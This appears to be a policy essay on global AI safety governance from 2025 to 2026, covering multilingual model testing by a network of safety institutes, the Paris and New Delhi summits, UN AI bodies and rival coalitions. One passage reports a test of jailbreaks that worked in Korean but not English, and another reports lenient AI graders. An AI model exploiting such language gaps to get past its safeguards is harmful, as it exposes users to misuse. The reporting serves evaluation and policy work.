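Defenders of the Network's approach can reply that dangerous capabilities affect countries far from where a company built the model. A criminal in one country can use AI to attack a bank in another. If a British test leads a company to fix a weakness, people in Kenya are safer too. Few governments can do such testing, and even within the Network, two of the ten members have no record of running a model in its joint tests. Orembo accepts that the risks of advanced models are legitimate concerns and doubts that every African country could build a sophisticated testing institute.

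This is a good reason for a few institutes to specialise in difficult tests. It does not justify leaving other countries out of decisions about what to test, because making those decisions requires much less equipment.

The results in different languages partly support each side. They support the Network's focus on models because the choice of model often mattered more than the language. In the third test, the two agents together passed about 35% of tasks in Kiswahili and about 40% in English, while their pass rates in Kiswahili differed by 31 percentage points. A government that learned which agent was which would know most of what it needed to choose between them. The published report does not identify the agents, so governments outside the Network cannot use it to make that choice.

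The critics' best evidence comes from the grading. The AI judges in the third test disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff put the average disagreement for Kiswahili at 39.6%. In most languages the judges graded too leniently, for example by missing that an agent had already carried out part of a harmful request. A country that relied on automatic grading could therefore think a system was safer than it was, and would need speakers of its own languages to find the mistake.

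Weak safeguards in one language are also a risk for everyone else. In the second test, South Korea's institute examined 127 jailbreaks that produced different results in Korean and English. Of these, 98 worked only in Korean and 29 only in English. Someone in London can write to a model in Korean or Kiswahili as easily as someone in Seoul or Nairobi, so even an institute concerned only with misuse has good reason to test many languages.

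The Network can test some languages without adding new members. It tested Hindi and Telugu without India, because the existing institutes could find speakers. But speakers who live abroad may not know about local kinds of fraud, and a language can vary a lot within one country. Chenai Chair, who directs a centre for African languages, pointed out at the February launch that people in Nairobi and Mombasa speak Kiswahili very differently. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft added that evaluators have to repeat their tests as systems change, which makes covering thousands of languages very expensive.

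The Network chose the languages for its second test partly based on which ones the institutes' staff could speak. Kiswahili was the only African language in the second and third tests, most likely because Kenya has a seat in the Network. Yoruba, which is widely spoken in Nigeria, was included only in the first test.

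## Wider summits, UN bodies and regional networks, 2025 and 2026

While the Network kept its original ten members, much larger forums formed alongside it. France and India hosted AI summits that drew delegates from more than 100 countries, and the United Nations set up a scientific panel and a dialogue open to all its members. Southeast Asian governments, China and a group of research organisations in developing countries also started their own bodies. These forums included many countries that the earlier ones had left out, but none can make a government or a company follow a rule.

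### The summits in Paris and New Delhi

France hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025, with India as co-chair. The signatories of the summit statement, as listed by the Prime Minister of Canada, were 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. They promised to narrow digital divides, help developing countries build AI capacity and set up the UN panel and dialogue. Some also launched a platform to support AI in the public interest, with help on data, computing power and training, but the statement included no funding figure.

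The United States and the United Kingdom, which with Singapore had led the Network's first joint test, refused to sign the statement that Brazil, China, India and South Africa all signed. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the British government thought the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off.

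India hosted the next summit, the first in the Global South, in New Delhi in February 2026. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and the UN's agricultural development fund. Costa Rica and Guatemala joined the declaration within days, bringing the total to 91 countries and organisations, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The table below counts only countries and leaves China out of the G77, as before.

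| Summit text | Countries | In the G77 | G77 share | African countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 3 |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 | 10 | 37% | 3 |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 | 16 | 28% | 7 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 | 40 | 45% | 12 |

The Paris text had more G77 signatories than the Bletchley one but a smaller G77 share, because many European countries also signed it. The New Delhi declaration has the highest G77 share of the four. Its endorsers include 29 of the 118 countries in the UN's count, while at most ten of them had joined the Hiroshima Friends Group. Africa is still the least represented region, with 12 of its 54 countries. Nigeria and South Africa endorsed the Paris statement but not the New Delhi one.

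The United States and Britain both endorsed the New Delhi text, which required very little of them. In most of the text, the endorsers "take note" of voluntary projects, such as a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of successful uses of AI and a shared library of testing tools. They wrote about "secure" and "trusted" AI, whereas the Paris signatories had called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The New Delhi endorsers also recognised the importance of voluntary, industry-led measures, and did not mention the UN panel or dialogue.

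An endorsement is also weak evidence of a government's wider views. The United States endorsed the declaration, but Michael Kratsios, the White House official who had explained America's entry into GPAI in 2020, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Perrigo, 2026, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*). China also endorsed the declaration, although it was almost absent from the summit, which fell in the week of Chinese New Year.

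As host, India did control the subject. The summit's slogan was "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", and most of its seven themes were about skills, access and development. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, told Perrigo that no credible AI summit in the West would have had such a slogan.

But India could not get everything developing countries had asked for. In the months before the summit, the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, held 22 preparatory events in cities including Cairo, Johannesburg and New York. *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Yadav, Heyes and Sarma, 2026) reports that participants in Cairo proposed one international fund for AI infrastructure and another for AI in many languages. Neither fund is in the declaration.

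Getting to New Delhi also cost money. The Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026* (2026) describes a programme that supported travel for four dozen academics and civil society experts, mostly from the Global South. Such funding is useful, but it depends on sponsors and has to be raised again for each summit.

### What the companies promised

The most specific result in New Delhi was a pair of voluntary commitments that AI companies made on February 19. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture India's AI Trajectory From Consensus to Capability* lists the participants as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and four Indian developers, Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket.

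The first commitment is to share anonymised, aggregated information on how people use AI. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* explains that this should help governments make policy on jobs, skills and productivity. The second is to strengthen the testing of AI systems in different languages and settings. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call this commitment the first of its kind and credit years of research and advocacy for it, but note that it is not binding.

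Abhishek Singh of the government's IndiaAI Mission said that a member of his team had led the talks on the New Delhi commitments. This is a bigger role than any developing country had in the G7's code of conduct for AI companies. But the terms are milder than those of the G7 code, which covers the whole life of an advanced system. The New Delhi commitments cover two subjects on which the companies had little reason to resist, since better performance in Hindi or Kiswahili also helps them sell their products.

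The language commitment could still achieve more than the Network's joint tests, because a company can test every model it makes and fix the problems it finds. The usage data are harder to judge. Data on how their citizens use AI would be very useful to governments, but a ministry in Dhaka or Lima cannot check the figures if each company decides what to collect and how to group it.

### How the UN created its panel and dialogue

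On August 26, 2025, the UN General Assembly set up both bodies without a vote in its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The UN's 2024 report had proposed both, along with a fund for AI that the resolution did not create.

Developing countries had more influence over this text than over any G7 or OECD text. *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025) describes how Costa Rica and Spain led the talks. Kenya negotiated for the G77 and China, which it could do only because the bloc's members had first agreed on what they wanted. Its lead negotiator was Tony Oweke, an economic adviser at its UN mission. Kenya's ambassador, Ekitela Lokaale, told Wanja that the result depended on the G77's trust and on other ambassadors who had broken deadlocks.

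The scientific panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They write a yearly assessment of existing AI research, as well as shorter papers on particular subjects. According to the Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus Now the Real Work Begins*, the rules require a balance of gender and geography among members, with one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist.

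The members come from all five of the UN's regional groups. The nominating countries that IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) names include at least nine in the G77:

- Africa: Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda
- Asia and the Pacific: Iran, Pakistan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates
- Latin America and the Caribbean: Saint Kitts and Nevis

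By comparison, no African government had a delegate in the OECD's expert group. Germany and the United States each had two nominees on the UN panel, so rich countries are well represented too.

The agreement of August 2025 did not last. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, as Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports. The other 72 member states did not vote. The United States could not stop the appointments, whereas a single objection at GPAI or the OECD would have been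 enough to block a new member.

### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. All 193 UN member states could take part, alongside companies, researchers and civil society groups. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the meeting and the six months of consultations before it, which produced more than 1,500 written submissions.

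In those submissions, governments were the only kind of participant to put capacity-building first, while most others ranked safety first. A forum for all governments is therefore likely to have a different agenda from one made up mainly of testing institutes and AI companies. One of the four main themes in Geneva was bridging the "AI divide", and another was safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

The scientific panel's first report, presented at the meeting, found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China about 15%, and all other countries roughly 10%. It also argued that the AI divide is a gap in the capacity to influence how AI develops as well as in access to the technology. The co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence. That probably protects the panel's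 reputation, but it leaves governments to decide how to address other countries' small share of computing power.

The first session produced a plan for more cooperation but no rules. Under a "Dialogue of Dialogues", the UN would connect existing AI initiatives and help smaller coalitions work on shared problems. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports that Costa Rica proposed a modest goal for 2027, with countries agreeing on basic terms, comparable risk categories, common ways to document systems and report incidents, and methods for testing in many languages. This goal overlaps with the work of the Network, of which Costa Rica is not a member.

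The Dialogue's future is uncertain. The General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027, although the panel's term runs to February 2029. Chatham House notes that a new secretary-general could give the Dialogue less attention but could not abolish it, because the General Assembly created it. A White House adviser represented the United States in Geneva and spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

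In July 2026 the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, launched the AI for Good Global Commission with President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce. The commission is not open to all countries. It has about 44 members, including the leaders of Namibia, Nigeria, Rwanda, Singapore and Togo and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. Its priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. African leaders have more seats there than in any of the four early forums, but its purpose is to expand access to AI, and its members do not test advanced systems or write rules for them.

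### Southeast Asia's safety network

ASEAN leaders announced their own AI safety network, ASEAN AI SAFE, at a summit in Kuala Lumpur on October 26, 2025, according to ASEAN (2025). All 11 ASEAN countries are in the G77, but only Singapore belongs to the international Network of institutes.

The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* reports that ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the plan in January 2026 and that the secretariat will be in Kuala Lumpur. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said the network would help governments build capacity, prepare regulation and develop safeguards. He gave no opening date, staff numbers or budget, and it is unclear whether the secretariat has started work.

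The idea is sound, even if progress is slow. ASEAN has an advantage over the African Union because one of its members, Singapore, already runs a leading institute. Singapore could share the Network's methods with its neighbours and report their concerns to the Network. But it represents only itself there and has no obligation to speak for other ASEAN members such as Laos or the Philippines.

### Researchers without a government seat

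The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI began in New Delhi on February 20, 2026. Its members are research and civil society organisations from Asia, Africa and Latin America. The founders are Digital Futures Lab, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil, the International Innovation Corps and a centre for responsible AI at the Indian university IIT Madras.

Urvashi Aneja, who directs Digital Futures Lab, said at the launch that many developing countries were unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. She argued that independent groups could fill the gap because they work close to where people use AI and can find problems that laboratory tests miss. Digital Watch's transcript lists five projects for the first year:

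- tests of how AI systems perform in different languages
- a classification of harms related to gender, for use in reporting incidents
- guidance for governments that buy AI systems
- better evaluation methods, with a study of effects on labour markets
- an assessment of AI tools for doctors and other health workers

Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example from Malawi of what such tests could find. A pregnant woman might tell a health advice service that her waters had broken, which means she needs medical care. The local phrase for this translates literally as "I have thrown away water". A system that missed the meaning would not send her to a clinic, even if it had passed every safety test in English.

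The work on procurement may turn out to be the most powerful, because a government that buys AI for its hospitals can refuse a product that fails such a test, even without a seat in any international forum. Researchers on the other projects have to persuade companies or governments to act on their findings.

Philip Thigo, who had just criticised the exclusion of developing countries from AI safety, suggested that the new network set up regional branches and publish its own report on AI safety. Aneja replied that the network already planned regional hubs, and said that India's AI safety institute would join its steering committee. That would link the network to one government, but not to the international Network.

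### China's organisation

China offers developing countries another organization to join. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to create it in Shanghai a year later. China presents it as a way to help countries build their own AI industries and contrasts it with exclusive clubs.

Tanner and colleagues report that, in a closed discussion that month, some experts described the organisation as more for show than a source of clear commitments, with no Western members and few African ones. The remark about Africa seems unfair, since ten of the 29 signatories are African, more than in the Hiroshima process, GPAI and the Network combined. The criticism about commitments is better founded. Participants thought that Chinese companies had done more for other countries by releasing AI models for anyone to use than Chinese diplomats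 had through agreements.

China will probably have the most influence in an organisation that it proposed and hosts. A developing country that joins may therefore find that one large power sets the agenda, much as seven do in the G7. But it can keep its ties to the G7's process, as Brazil, Cambodia and Serbia have done.

India stayed out, although many of its partners in the BRICS group of large emerging economies joined. The Week's opinion article *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) suggests security concerns and India's other alliances as possible reasons, and warns that India could lose influence over international rules by standing apart. In the same year, however, India hosted a summit, brokered commitments from the largest AI companies and joined a selective group led by the United States.

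### The San Francisco Declaration

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of computer chips, rare earths and other things AI depends on. India joined in February 2026, during the AI summit it hosted (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). By June the group had 24 signatories, including five Latin American countries that had just joined: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama.

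On November 15, 2026, ten Pax Silica countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026) lists them as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. They agreed to protect sensitive technologies from theft and safeguard ports, energy systems and communications networks. They also plan working groups on subjects such as AI policy, supply chains and the security of AI systems.

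Four of the ten signatories are in the G77, a much higher share than the Network's two of nine. By the income test, only India is from the Global South, since Qatar, Singapore and the Emirates are all rich. No African or Latin American country signed, including Kenya, which is in the Network, and the five Latin American members of Pax Silica. Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission are expected to join next, according to media reports cited in the Deccan Chronicle's *India Joins US-Led Pact on AI Supply Chains* (2026).

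This suggests that small groups have become more willing to include developing countries that have something the other members need, such as investment money, engineers or a large market. Poor countries with none of these are no more likely to be invited than they were in 2018, and universal groups have not replaced the small ones.

Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the signatories "an exclusive small circle" that is politicising the AI supply chain. The Chinese state newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, because China is the main rival that the group wants to depend on less. Bean, who supports the project, considers the group well placed to succeed in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, but acknowledges complaints that it is unfocused, non-binding and inconsistent in its choice of members, with Canada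 and Mexico missing.

### Do universal bodies close the gap?

Supporters of the UN bodies can argue that the problem of representation is now largely solved. Every government can speak at the Global Dialogue, developing countries helped to design it, and scientists from every region assess the evidence. More than one participant in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe saw Geneva as the first real chance for Global South governments to shape AI governance.

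The opposing argument is that these governments have joined bodies that achieve little. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that companies build the most advanced systems almost entirely in the United States, and to a small extent in China, so nothing forces those two countries to coordinate with the rest. Chatham House similarly concludes that the UN's plan cannot bind either country or compete with Pax Silica or China's organisation.

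Differences in access to advanced models support the sceptics. The American institute, CAISI, has agreements to test new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The UN panel, by contrast, reviews research that others have published. After the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in 2026, many countries in Pax Silica, a group led by the United States, wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American systems. Countries outside the group had even less protection.

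Public money is also easier to find in the selective group. The State Department plans three Pax Silica grants of $1 million to $50 million each, starting with a pilot project to track shipments through Panama's ports. Several experts told Tanner and colleagues that this is small for the group's ambitions. But the UN resolution created no fund, and the New Delhi declaration contains no budget.

Still, the sceptics expect more of the UN than the early forums delivered. Those forums' AI texts were also voluntary, but the forums started earlier on definitions, principles and tests that others later used. The UN bodies could do the same for incident reports or multilingual testing, where no text has yet become the standard. This makes Costa Rica's proposal promising, provided that the Dialogue continues beyond 2027.

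The sceptics are right about testing the most advanced systems, because the universal bodies have none of the access, secrecy and equipment it requires. But a meeting of 193 governments is a better place than a network of ten to decide which harms matter and what help countries need.

### Too many networks

Developing countries also have to choose among forums, a problem that hardly existed in 2018. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the centre at IIT Madras, raised this problem at the launch of the network he had helped to found. He listed a network in Africa for building capacity, another in China that nobody on the panel seemed to have heard of, a UN initiative to link training institutes, and his own. He said there were "just too many of these initiatives" and that each risked chasing its own small piece of the pie.

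Ravindran worried partly about money, because a donor such as the Gates Foundation will not pay for every network. Staff are as scarce as money. A rich country can send different people to Geneva, Shanghai and San Francisco, but a small ministry may have only two or three officials who understand AI, and each new forum takes them away from work at home. Governments with few specialists could join every forum without preparing properly for any of them.

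Countries that can choose between American, Chinese and UN offers may get better terms, and no single power controls all the forums. But this competition mostly helps large countries like India and Brazil, which others are eager to recruit.

Ravindran wanted the new networks to coordinate, and hoped his own would become part of the international network of institutes, representing countries that have no institute. He also suggested they work on problems no country can solve alone, rather than repeat the same national project in two places. Testing AI in Kiswahili would be a good candidate. Kenya has the seat in the Network and some experience of the work, but millions of people in Tanzania also speak the language, and their government has no part in the tests.
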